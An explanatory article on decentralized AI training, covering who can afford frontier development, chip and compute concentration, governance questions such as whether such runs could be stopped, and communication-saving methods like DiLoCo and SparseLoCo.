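# Decentralized AI training: access to frontier development, fault tolerance and safety oversight

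## What does it mean to train an AI model across independent nodes?

Decentralized training means training one AI model on computers that belong to many independent parties and exchange data over the internet, with little or no central coordination. Companies still train nearly all large AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, in data centres where a single operator runs thousands of identical chips on a purpose-built network. Few organisations can afford such a site, so researchers and start-ups want to pool hardware already in universities, small firms and homes to let more people take part in building advanced AI. This prospect worries some people who work on AI oversight. Many proposals for regulating AI depend on decentralized training staying far behind the data centres, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI,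 a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI.

### How training works

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in a stretch of text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its output depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, which start out random. Training improves them by repeating one short procedure:

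1. The software takes a batch of training text.
2. The model predicts each next token in the batch, and a score called the loss measures how far off the predictions were.
3. Working back through the layers, the software computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that determines the small change each parameter should undergo.
4. An update rule, the optimizer, makes those changes, and the next batch begins.

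The simplest update is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the full set of parameters, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The gradient is subtracted because it points towards higher loss. Each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so work on the thousandth update can't start until the 999th is complete.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million. This took roughly 235,000 updates, by Epoch AI's calculation. No single chip could do such a job. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 high-end processors (GPUs). One GPU would need about 2,400 years to do the work that 16,384 do in 54 days, and a model of that size would not fit in its memory.

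Chips that split a training job have to communicate, because each one processes only part of the batch or holds only part of the parameters, and the next update depends on results from all of them. In a conventional run, the chips work in lockstep. They all compute, exchange results and apply the same update before starting the next step, so one slow or broken chip holds up the rest.

### Fast links and slow links

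Data centres are built for this exchange. NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, sells a network switch with 144 ports that each carry 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s). The links inside a single server are even faster.

Home connections run at tens to hundreds of megabits per second (Mb/s), a megabit being a thousandth of a gigabit. They also upload more slowly than they download, which matters for training because a node (one participating computer, or a small group working as a unit) has to send results as well as receive them. In the United Kingdom, Ookla (2026), a company that measures internet speeds, found median download speeds of 68 to 273 Mb/s across six large providers in the first half of 2026, but median upload speeds of 19 to 70 Mb/s. BT had the highest upload figure, though it may overstate what BT's typical customer gets, since ISPreview's *Ookla H1 2026 Study Names the Fastest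 Big UK Fixed Broadband Providers* (2026) could not establish whether the study had left out BT's slower, older lines. One port of the NVIDIA switch carries more than 11,000 times as much data per second as BT's median upload.

Delay is a separate problem. A message crosses a data-centre network in a few microseconds, while a round trip between two homes takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

Epoch AI calculated how long the ordinary training procedure would take over such links. At a typical consumer upload speed of 60 Mb/s, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years. A single 800 Gb/s port could move the same data in under a minute, and a real cluster uses many ports at once. Training over the internet therefore needs methods that send far less data.

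### Two ways to divide the work

Under data parallelism, every node holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. The nodes then average their gradients. With K nodes and equal shares, the common gradient is g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K. The copies stay identical because every node applies the same update. Nodes can join or leave fairly easily, since each does the same job. But each needs enough memory to hold the entire model, and the gradient it has to share is about as large as the model.

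Pipeline parallelism splits the model itself across nodes. The first node holds the first few layers, the second holds the next few, and so on through the model. Each node processes its input and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next. After the last node computes the loss, gradient information travels back along the chain, and each node updates its own layers. Several small batches move through the chain at once to keep nodes from sitting idle. This lets a machine with little memory help train a model far too big for it to hold. However, if a node drops out and has no replacement, training stops.

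Most large runs combine the two. Agora, a system from the start-up Pluralis Research, split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and kept copies of each stage on several machines, so that work could be rerouted if a machine was missing. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes runs that mix gaming GPUs in people's homes with machines rented from cloud companies.

### From volunteer computing to language models

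Pooling strangers' computers is a much older idea than language models. Projects such as SETI@home and Folding@home, which simulates proteins, sent each volunteer a separate piece of work, so no volunteer had to wait for another. Training does not divide into independent pieces in this way, as Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) explained in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*. Their proposal, Learning@home, used a model made of many small sub-networks, or "experts", of which only a few handle any given input. If one expert failed to respond, the system could leave it out. They designed it for home connections and for a pool in which 5 to 20 per cent of computers fail at least once a day. Their own experiments used four gaming GPUs, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey of the field by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025). In 2024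 the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners produced INTELLECT-1. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first model of 10 billion parameters trained collaboratively across the globe. It was trained with DiLoCo, a method in which nodes work alone for many steps and synchronize only occasionally.

### Distributed and decentralized training

A training run spread over several sites may still involve only one party. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes the number of sites a run uses from the number of parties that contribute to it.

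| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized training: Grok 3, from xAI | Distributed training: GPT-4.5, from OpenAI |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical; no example given | Decentralized training: INTELLECT-1 |

The empty cell would describe, say, several universities that each bought chips for one shared hall.

Their definitions are slightly stricter than the grid's. They define distributed training as having a central entity that coordinates distant sites, and decentralized training as using compute from a community with no central coordinator. By that standard, INTELLECT-1 is only partly decentralized. Many parties supplied its hardware, but its nodes joined a shared private network and reported to a master record that tracked which of them were still running. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized, so it makes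 sense to treat decentralization as a matter of degree.

Other writers define these terms differently, which causes confusion. "Distributed training" once meant any training on more than one GPU, which is now how all frontier models (the most capable models of their time) are trained. Dong and colleagues call both many-site arrangements "decentralized" and distinguish "organizational" from "community-driven" versions. Their main example of the organizational kind is Llama 3, although they note that its 16,000 GPUs were in one data centre. Epoch AI has also used "decentralized" for a single company's linked sites.

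An engineering method that lets nodes synchronize less often helps both a company with five data centres and a community with five hundred small machines. For policy, however, it matters who controls the run. A large company spreads its training across sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs in 2025 needed well above 100 megawatts, and they cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Each of the company's sites is still big, and the company can still answer a regulator's questions or stop the run. Distributed training thus tends to help the firms that already lead.

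In a decentralized run, the hardware has many owners, possibly in many countries, and if the run were fully decentralized, nobody could switch it off. A rule for operators of large data centres would cover OpenAI's several sites but could miss such a network entirely. Restricting the training methods that both use would burden both. Current decentralized runs fall in between, since they still have organisers whom an authority could approach.

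### Four meanings of "open"

Supporters of decentralized training often call it open. This can mean that anyone may contribute compute, start a run, inspect it or use the result, and a project can be open in some of these ways but not others.

Researchers classify decentralized training runs by who may contribute. A whitelisted run accepts only participants the organisers have approved, while a permissionless run admits anyone who follows the protocol. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a permissionless run for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, in which people could take part "without needing approval, coordination, or identification". Among larger projects, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, class INTELLECT-1 and Consilience (a 40-billion-parameter model from the start-up Nous Research) as whitelisted, and their own 72-billion-parameter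 model as permissionless.

Hardware and connection requirements can also keep participants out. The Covenant run expected each participant to bring at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which are data-centre chips. Agora accepted much less powerful machines, but a central service run by Pluralis controlled admission. The service could check a newcomer's memory and connection, verify that it was running unaltered software, and require it to authenticate itself. It also issued credentials that expired, so the operator could remove a node by not renewing them. After testing, Avraham and colleagues set a minimum connection of 200 Mb/s, tested in both directions. The median upload speed at all six British providers in Ookla's data is well below that. They call the run permissionless but say it "was not decentralized", because it needed particular nodes belonging to Pluralis. This is a looser sense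 of "permissionless" than the one in the 2025 paper, since nobody had to be chosen in advance but everybody had to be admitted through the central service.

Starting a run means deciding what to train, on which data and for how long. Opening these decisions to outsiders is still mostly an ambition. In Pluralis' essay *A Third Path*, the company's founder complains that outsiders cannot help develop the next Llama model, and would need millions of dollars for a training run even if they had the code and data. Pluralis hopes to build a system in which someone with only "a credible, good idea" could attract enough compute to carry it out. So far, the companies that built the training systems have also started the large runs, although others can use published code to start their own if they can find contributors.

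Inspection can cover the training data, the code, versions of the model saved during training, or just a chart of progress. Jaghouar and colleagues released all of these for INTELLECT-1. With only a public dashboard, an outsider can see from a falling loss curve that training is working, but not what the training text contained.

Who can use a model depends mainly on whether the developer publishes its weights, the parameters needed to run it. Covenant-72B has open weights under an Apache licence, which permits commercial use. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues instead propose that participants train and serve a model together, each holding only a part, so that no participant ever has access to the complete weights. Avraham and colleagues explain that the aim is to keep the model's value within the network that paid for it.

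Suppose a company called Lantern wants to train a translation model. Anyone with a gaming computer can install its software and join anonymously. Only Lantern's staff choose the model's design and training text, and they publish a live chart of the loss but no list of the documents. When the run ends, the weights stay split across the network, and everyone, including contributors, pays for each translation. Lantern can truthfully advertise the run as permissionless, but a contributor who dislikes the choice of languages has no say in it. A researcher who suspects that the data includes private letters cannot check, and a school that wants to run the model on its own computer cannot get a copy.

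## Who is locked out of frontier AI development, and by what?

Cost is the obvious barrier to training a frontier model, but a well-funded newcomer would still have to find advanced chips, connect them, and compete for data-centre capacity that other companies reserved years ago.

### The price of a frontier run

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, the record cost has risen roughly tenfold since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford, forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued.

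Poleg's figures for each run include only energy and the part of the hardware's working life that the run uses up, but someone has to buy the hardware first. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The final run is also a small part of what a developer spends. Before that run, the developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Over a year,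 MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, and Denain and Wu estimate that each spent roughly $30 million of that on final runs.

Following the frontier costs far less than leading it. A follower can read published research, train on the output of leading models, or learn from a rival's success that something is possible. If this saves followers money on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax's share was about twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Even a follower's budget is far more than a university department or new start-up can afford.

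The leaders' costs have kept climbing. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That total includes serving customers as well as research.

### Scarce chips and few owners

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a frontier project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. Computation keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the H100 does seventeen times as much work per dollar as NVIDIA's leading chip of 2016. But the leading developers buy the better chips too, so the improvement does little to help small buyers catch up. Older hardware also soon stops being used for frontier training. For recent designs, the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier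 model trained on it is 3.9 years.

Manufacturers can't quickly make more advanced AI chips. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the fast memory inside them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. All of these companies have to expand before total output can grow much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the largest cloud and internet companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year, and that this would still not buy enough computing to meet demand.

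Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out, so it shows OpenAI and Anthropic with very little compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much compute five leading developers have available to use, expressed as an equivalent number of H100 chips.

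| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025, in millions of H100s (90% range) | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or two fifths of the 15.7 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide in December 2025. The rest does other work, such as choosing advertisements and serving ordinary cloud customers. A good deal of AI compute is not used by the frontier developers, though the same few cloud companies own much of it.

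AI compute is distributed just as unevenly between countries. Since 2022, 72 per cent of it has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined.

### Clusters and contracts

Training a frontier model requires fast links between chips, so owning chips in different buildings is not enough. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that the network joining the chips in a cluster accounts for 9 to 13 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model. A single run often needs hundreds of high-end GPUs with fast links between them, which Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, describe as far beyond the reach of most universities and smaller firms.

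Universities have some advanced hardware. The Ohio Supercomputer Center, for example, runs three generations of NVIDIA chips. But a university cluster may serve dozens of unrelated research groups, so no group can count on having all of it for months. When Luo and colleagues joined machines at several universities to test their training system, the larger of their two models had about one billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has hundreds of times as many.

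A company that wants a large cluster to itself usually has to commit to it long in advance. Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of future spending commitments in a share-sale filing, mostly for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Eight days later the company raised the figure to $900.9 billion. About half of that falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

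The total overstates what Anthropic is certain to pay. About $213.8 billion of the earlier figure depended on conditions or came with a right to cancel, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But some agreements may require Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring.

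A start-up can't make promises on this scale because no supplier would believe them, so it has to rent for shorter periods, which can cost more. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Nolan reported that the company blamed short-term compute for most of a $567 million operating loss in a quarter when it took in $17 billion.

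Long contracts help suppliers finance data centres that might otherwise never have been built, but they also take chips away from other buyers. While chip factories can't keep up with demand, the buyers who commit earliest and for longest are likely to be served first.

### Three risks of relying on one provider

Anyone who can't own a cluster has to rent one, and even a frontier developer may depend on a few suppliers. A supplier's systems can fail, a customer can get stuck on bad terms, or the supplier can refuse to serve them.

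On 20 October 2025, a fault in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, disrupted many apps and websites for much of the day, including Snapchat and Signal. Amazon traced the problem to automated software that manages internet addresses. The software had left the address record of a widely used database service empty, and the failure spread to many other services that relied on that database. For hours, customers could not reliably start new machines in the region, even though the computers themselves were working.

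Commercial dependence is less visible and lasts longer. The UK's competition regulator concluded in July 2025 that technical differences between clouds and fees for moving data out of them discourage customers from switching. Large AI developers face this problem too. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing AI products, invest in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from what it rents (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In 2026 it also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, which owns another competitor.

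Anthropic can protect itself to some extent because it has built software that moves work between four kinds of chip at several cloud companies, and it has begun leasing its own data centres. But the software took years of heavy investment, and a small customer whose code is written for one supplier's chips doesn't have these options.

Refusal can come from a company's terms of service or from a government. The clearest case is the United States' export controls on China, which have covered advanced AI chips broadly since October 2022. NVIDIA responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market that complied with the rules. In April 2025 the US government extended the controls to one of these chips, the H20, after Chinese firms had made plans that relied on it. The government partly loosened the rules later that year.

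Export controls greatly limit China's access to AI chips but do not cut it off. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. It also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Chinese customers can also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI notes is generally legal, subject to limits on use and checks against sanctions lists.

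This lock-out is deliberate, and its supporters would regard wider access as a failure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls because selling China three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

More independent nodes would help most with outages. If the nodes have different owners, power supplies and internet connections, one fault is unlikely to stop them all unless they share some other weak point. The Amazon failure began in software that many services relied on, and a training network with a single admission service, like Agora's, could fail in a similar way. A customer can get much of the same protection by keeping a standby system with a second cloud company.

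Decentralized training would help less with commercial dependence. More sellers would give buyers more bargaining power, provided a buyer's software runs on every seller's machines and the network itself doesn't become hard to leave.

Whether a decentralized network can help someone who has been refused computing power depends on who refused them. If one cloud company turns away a lawful customer, other hardware owners can take the work. If a government blocks chip sales to a country, a network doesn't add to that country's supply. It could only connect people there to nodes abroad, whose owners still have to obey their own countries' laws. A permissionless network that doesn't identify its users can't check them against a sanctions list, so it would be open both to a university that a cloud company had unfairly refused and to a military laboratory under sanctions.

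### Why widen access?

One argument for wider access is that outsiders need it to check the developers' work. Luo and colleagues complain that companies build the most capable models behind closed doors, which limits independent review and makes results hard to reproduce. Researchers can answer some questions only by training models themselves. To find out whether a certain kind of training text makes a model deceptive, for instance, a researcher would ideally train one version with the text and another without it.

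Supporters of decentralized training also hope it will increase competition. The market has few firms and their relationships are tangled, as Anthropic's relations with its suppliers show, but they do compete on price. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The worry is therefore more about what a few firms could do once customers depend on them than about high prices today.

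Governments have a further reason to want training capacity, since a country that relies on foreign chips and models can lose access to them because of a decision made abroad. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralized methods could let countries train a model together while each keeps its data at home. The resulting models could reflect local conditions better because they could learn from records that their owners would not give to a foreign company.

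The most far-reaching argument for wider access is that it could prevent a loss of power. Governments and employers need ordinary people to work, pay taxes and cooperate, which gives people power over them. If AI systems come to do most of the work, that power weakens and shifts to whoever controls the systems. Kryś and colleagues suggest that wider access could protect both individuals and nations from this economic and political disempowerment. They also cite a stronger view, that people can't rely on central providers at all and need the capabilities spread widely, perhaps through cheap, collectively owned models.

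One weakness in this argument is that being able to train a model doesn't make a small group the equal of a company with a million chips. Kryś and colleagues themselves expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead, partly because they can copy any training method a community invents. Wider access might still prevent a complete monopoly, which is a more modest aim and easier to defend. It would also spread any harm the models can do.

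### Using a model takes much less than training one

Most people who want access to AI want to use a model, which takes far less computing than training one. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, because the backward pass through the layers takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about as much arithmetic as generating 44 trillion tokens, or 44 billion answers if a typical answer is 1,000 tokens long. A university where 40,000 people each asked 20 questions a day would take about 150 years to use that many answers. The difference in cost is smaller, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train, but it is still very large.

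For many purposes, access to a finished model is enough. A small firm can build a product on a rented model, and a hospital can adapt one to its own records for a tiny fraction of the price of a frontier run. Researchers can test how a model behaves without having trained it, although they can't see what went into it.

Access through a provider brings back the risks of relying on one. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would stop selling to any company, wherever it operates, that is majority-owned by firms based in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China. Scarcity could also shut people out. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for generated tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold, which points to higher prices or rationing.

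Open weights remove part of this dependence, because a developer can't take back a model people have already downloaded. But running a large model for millions of people still requires expensive data-centre hardware. Anyone who relies on published weights also needs somebody else to keep training and publishing new ones. Kryś and colleagues consider the possibility that the companies now releasing open weights will stop. People who wanted an up-to-date model outside those companies' control would then have to train it themselves.

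## How can computers joined only by the internet train one model?

The main obstacle is the time that nodes spend exchanging gradients. Epoch AI calculated how large a model could be if every node held a full copy, had a 60 Mb/s connection and spent no more than ten minutes on each exchange. In ten minutes, the connection can carry 60 × 600 = 36,000 megabits, half for sending and half for receiving, so the gradient can be at most 18,000 megabits. At 32 bits per parameter, that allows a model of 562.5 million parameters, or roughly 600 million.

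DeepSeek-V3 is more than a thousand times larger than the small model. Even the small model would train very slowly, because the nodes would stop for ten minutes after every batch to exchange data. Over 100,000 updates, these stops would add up to almost two years.

Communication time is the number of exchanges times the bits in each one, divided by connection speed. Volunteers can't do much about their connections, so researchers have looked for ways to synchronize less often, send fewer bits each time, and keep chips working while data is in transit. Some also split the model across nodes, so that the nodes mostly exchange something smaller than a gradient.

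### Synchronizing less often

DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, an older family of methods for training on data that stays on separate devices. One round works as follows:

1. Every node starts with a copy of the same parameters, θ, and its own share of the training data.
2. Each node trains its copy for H ordinary steps without contacting the others. Node i finishes with its own parameters, θᵢ.
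3. The node works out its pseudo-gradient, the total change it has made: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The K nodes average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K)/K.
5. A second update rule, the outer optimizer, applies this average to the parameters that the round began with: θ ← OuterOpt(θ, Δ). Every node copies the result and starts the next round.

Step 3 subtracts each node's new parameters from the old ones because optimizers subtract gradients, so the two minus signs cancel. Suppose a parameter starts the round at 1.00 and three nodes move it to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.80. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.20, which average 0.12. The simplest outer update, θ ← θ − Δ, gives 0.88, the average of the three nodes' values.

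DiLoCo's outer optimizer does more than average. It uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a fading total, v, of past pseudo-gradients:

v ← μv + Δ, then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here η is the outer learning rate, and μ, often 0.9, controls how slowly old changes fade. If the nodes keep changing a parameter in the same direction, it moves further each round. Plain averaging performed poorly in Douillard and colleagues' tests.

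The nodes' models drift apart during their H steps, so DiLoCo is not equivalent to ordinary training, and averaging the models could produce one that is worse than any of them. Theory offers limited reassurance, so the case for DiLoCo rests mainly on experiments. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that the averaged pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function.

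In the original experiment, eight nodes trained a 150-million-parameter model for 64,000 steps each and synchronized every 500 steps, so they communicated 128 times instead of 64,000. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary synchronized training with the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30. Running the ordinary method for eight times as many steps lowered perplexity to 14.72 but took eight times as long.

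When Douillard and colleagues increased the number of training steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000, communication fell by a factor of 20 and perplexity rose by only 2.9 per cent. But their largest model had only 400 million parameters. Most of their runs began from a model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training, though starting from random parameters made little difference.

### What extra nodes cost

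Charles and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of up to 10 billion parameters, with H set to 30 for the main comparisons. They kept the total amount of training data the same regardless of the number of nodes. The table shows the change in loss compared with ordinary data-parallel training, so a positive number means a worse model.

| Model size (parameters) | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
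|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

DiLoCo can produce a better model than ordinary training even with one node, when it saves no communication, because the outer momentum helps by itself. Adding nodes makes the model worse, but the penalty is smaller for larger models. It's unclear how far that trend continues, since the penalty with four nodes rose from 0.18 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 0.29 per cent at 10 billion.

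Small differences in loss can be expensive to make up. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one node to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data gives a similar answer. For a model with N parameters trained on K nodes, the loss is approximately

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × K^(0.0116)

Going from one node to eight raises the loss by about 2.4 per cent. Making the model 28 per cent larger would offset this increase. Charles and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the size, and the larger model needs about 1.6 times as much compute.

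If every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI gives this figure as a naive projection, and it goes far beyond the evidence, since Charles and colleagues never used more than eight nodes. The 2023 experiments used up to 64 nodes, but each extra node added data and computation. Moving from eight nodes to 64 multiplied the total work by eight and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. A larger model might have made better use of the additional data.

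Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, which partly makes up for this drawback. In ordinary training, batches much larger than the best size make the model noticeably worse, which limits how many nodes can usefully share the work. They also found that DiLoCo's best batch size grows with the number of nodes. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same amount of text, so the run finishes sooner.

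Bandwidth is still a problem for the largest models. In a simulation of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, ordinary data parallelism needed connections of about 324 Gb/s to keep the chips computing half the time. DiLoCo with 300 steps between exchanges needed only 1.7 Gb/s, but that is still more than twenty times the highest median upload speed that Ookla found among the large British providers.

### Sending while training continues

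In the original method, nodes work for a long time without using the network, then all send their full pseudo-gradients at once and wait for the exchange to finish. A later variant, Decoupled DiLoCo, also addresses this waiting. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes to avoid the burst of traffic.

The first change was to divide the model into fragments that synchronize at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, one might synchronize at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, but the nodes never have to send the whole model at once. For a 24-layer model, using fragments of three layers cuts the peak load to an eighth.

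Nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the shared version arrives, the local version has moved on, so the node blends them:

θ_local ← αθ_local + (1 − α)θ_shared

With α = 0.5, each counts equally. Delays of up to ten steps increased the loss by less than 0.2 per cent. This helps with slow messages as well as low bandwidth, because the chips lose no time to a delay if they have other work to do.

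Finally, nodes send each number in the pseudo-gradient in 4 bits instead of 32. One bit gives the sign and the other three give the rough size, as a power of two. The receiving nodes average the numbers at full precision. The rounding had no measurable effect on the finished model.

Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes of data to train a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens, while ordinary training exchanged 441 terabytes. Their losses were nearly the same, at 2.66 and 2.67 respectively. Over a 1 Gb/s connection, the streaming run would have taken 53 minutes and the ordinary run 109 hours.

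However, Douillard and colleagues mostly used two nodes, so these results provide little evidence about large networks. In their simulations, keeping chips busy 95 per cent of the time required 1 to 5 Gb/s of bandwidth, which is more practical for companies linking data centres than for people at home. DiLoCo also needs more memory than ordinary training. A node in an ordinary run stores three numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself and two running averages used by AdamW, the usual optimizer. DiLoCo adds a copy of the shared parameters and the outer momentum, bringing the total to five. The streaming version can keep most of the extra data in the computer's ordinary memory instead of the GPU's and fetch it one fragment at a time.

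### Sending only the largest changes

Quantization means using fewer bits for each number, as in Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit messages. Sparsification means leaving most of the numbers out. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, setting values to zero harmed the model but rounding them did not, and dropping values at random did the most harm.

SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, drops more than 98 per cent of the values and tries to limit the damage with error feedback. Each node remembers what it left out and adds it to later messages. Lidin and colleagues describe a round in equations that amount to the following:

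1. Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. After H local steps, node i computes its pseudo-gradient, as in DiLoCo.
2. sᵢ = Q(Top-k(βeᵢ + Δᵢ)). The node adds its store of unsent changes, eᵢ, after shrinking it by a factor β. Top-k keeps the k entries furthest from zero, and the quantizer Q rounds them. The node sends the result, sᵢ.
3. eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ − sᵢ. The node stores everything it has not sent, including the rounding errors.
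4. θ ← θ − α(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)/K. Every node averages the messages and applies the same outer update, with learning rate α.

In the Covenant run, β was 0.95. Suppose a parameter should change by a small amount, δ, every round, but δ is too small for the node to send. The store then grows as δ + 0.95δ + 0.95²δ and so on, reaching about 10δ after 14 rounds, and it could eventually approach 20δ. A small but persistent change can therefore become large enough to send, while one that keeps reversing mostly cancels out. Lidin and colleagues say that this allows heavy sparsification "without information loss", which is a little too strong, since β makes old changes fade by 5 per cent each round.

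The software divides the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 values and sends the 64 largest from each. Each of these takes 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position in the chunk (2¹² = 4,096). A chunk therefore takes 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, about 146 times less than the 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits needed to send every value at 32 bits.

Most of the message now consists of positions. Lidin and colleagues calculate that a perfect code could encode each position in about 7.36 bits instead of 12, which would shrink the message nearly 220-fold rather than 146-fold. They kept the simpler code because a more efficient one took too much extra processing.

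Two bits can distinguish only four values, so the choice of those values matters. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, describes a quantizer that divides the range around the average into four equal bins. The node sends the bin number for each value and a short table of the average value in each bin. Its experiments used models of 178 million to 2 billion parameters, with error feedback turned off for the first 5 per cent of rounds because this made training more stable.

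For a 72-billion-parameter model, the compressed message is about 2 gigabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes for the full pseudo-gradient. The Covenant nodes also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so in total each node uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a full 32-bit gradient at every step. Lidin and colleagues report that nodes computed for 20 minutes per round and then communicated for an average of 70 seconds, so they were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time.

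Downloading is harder to scale. In the Covenant run, every node downloaded the messages selected from all the other nodes and averaged them itself, so each node had to download more as the number of contributors grew.

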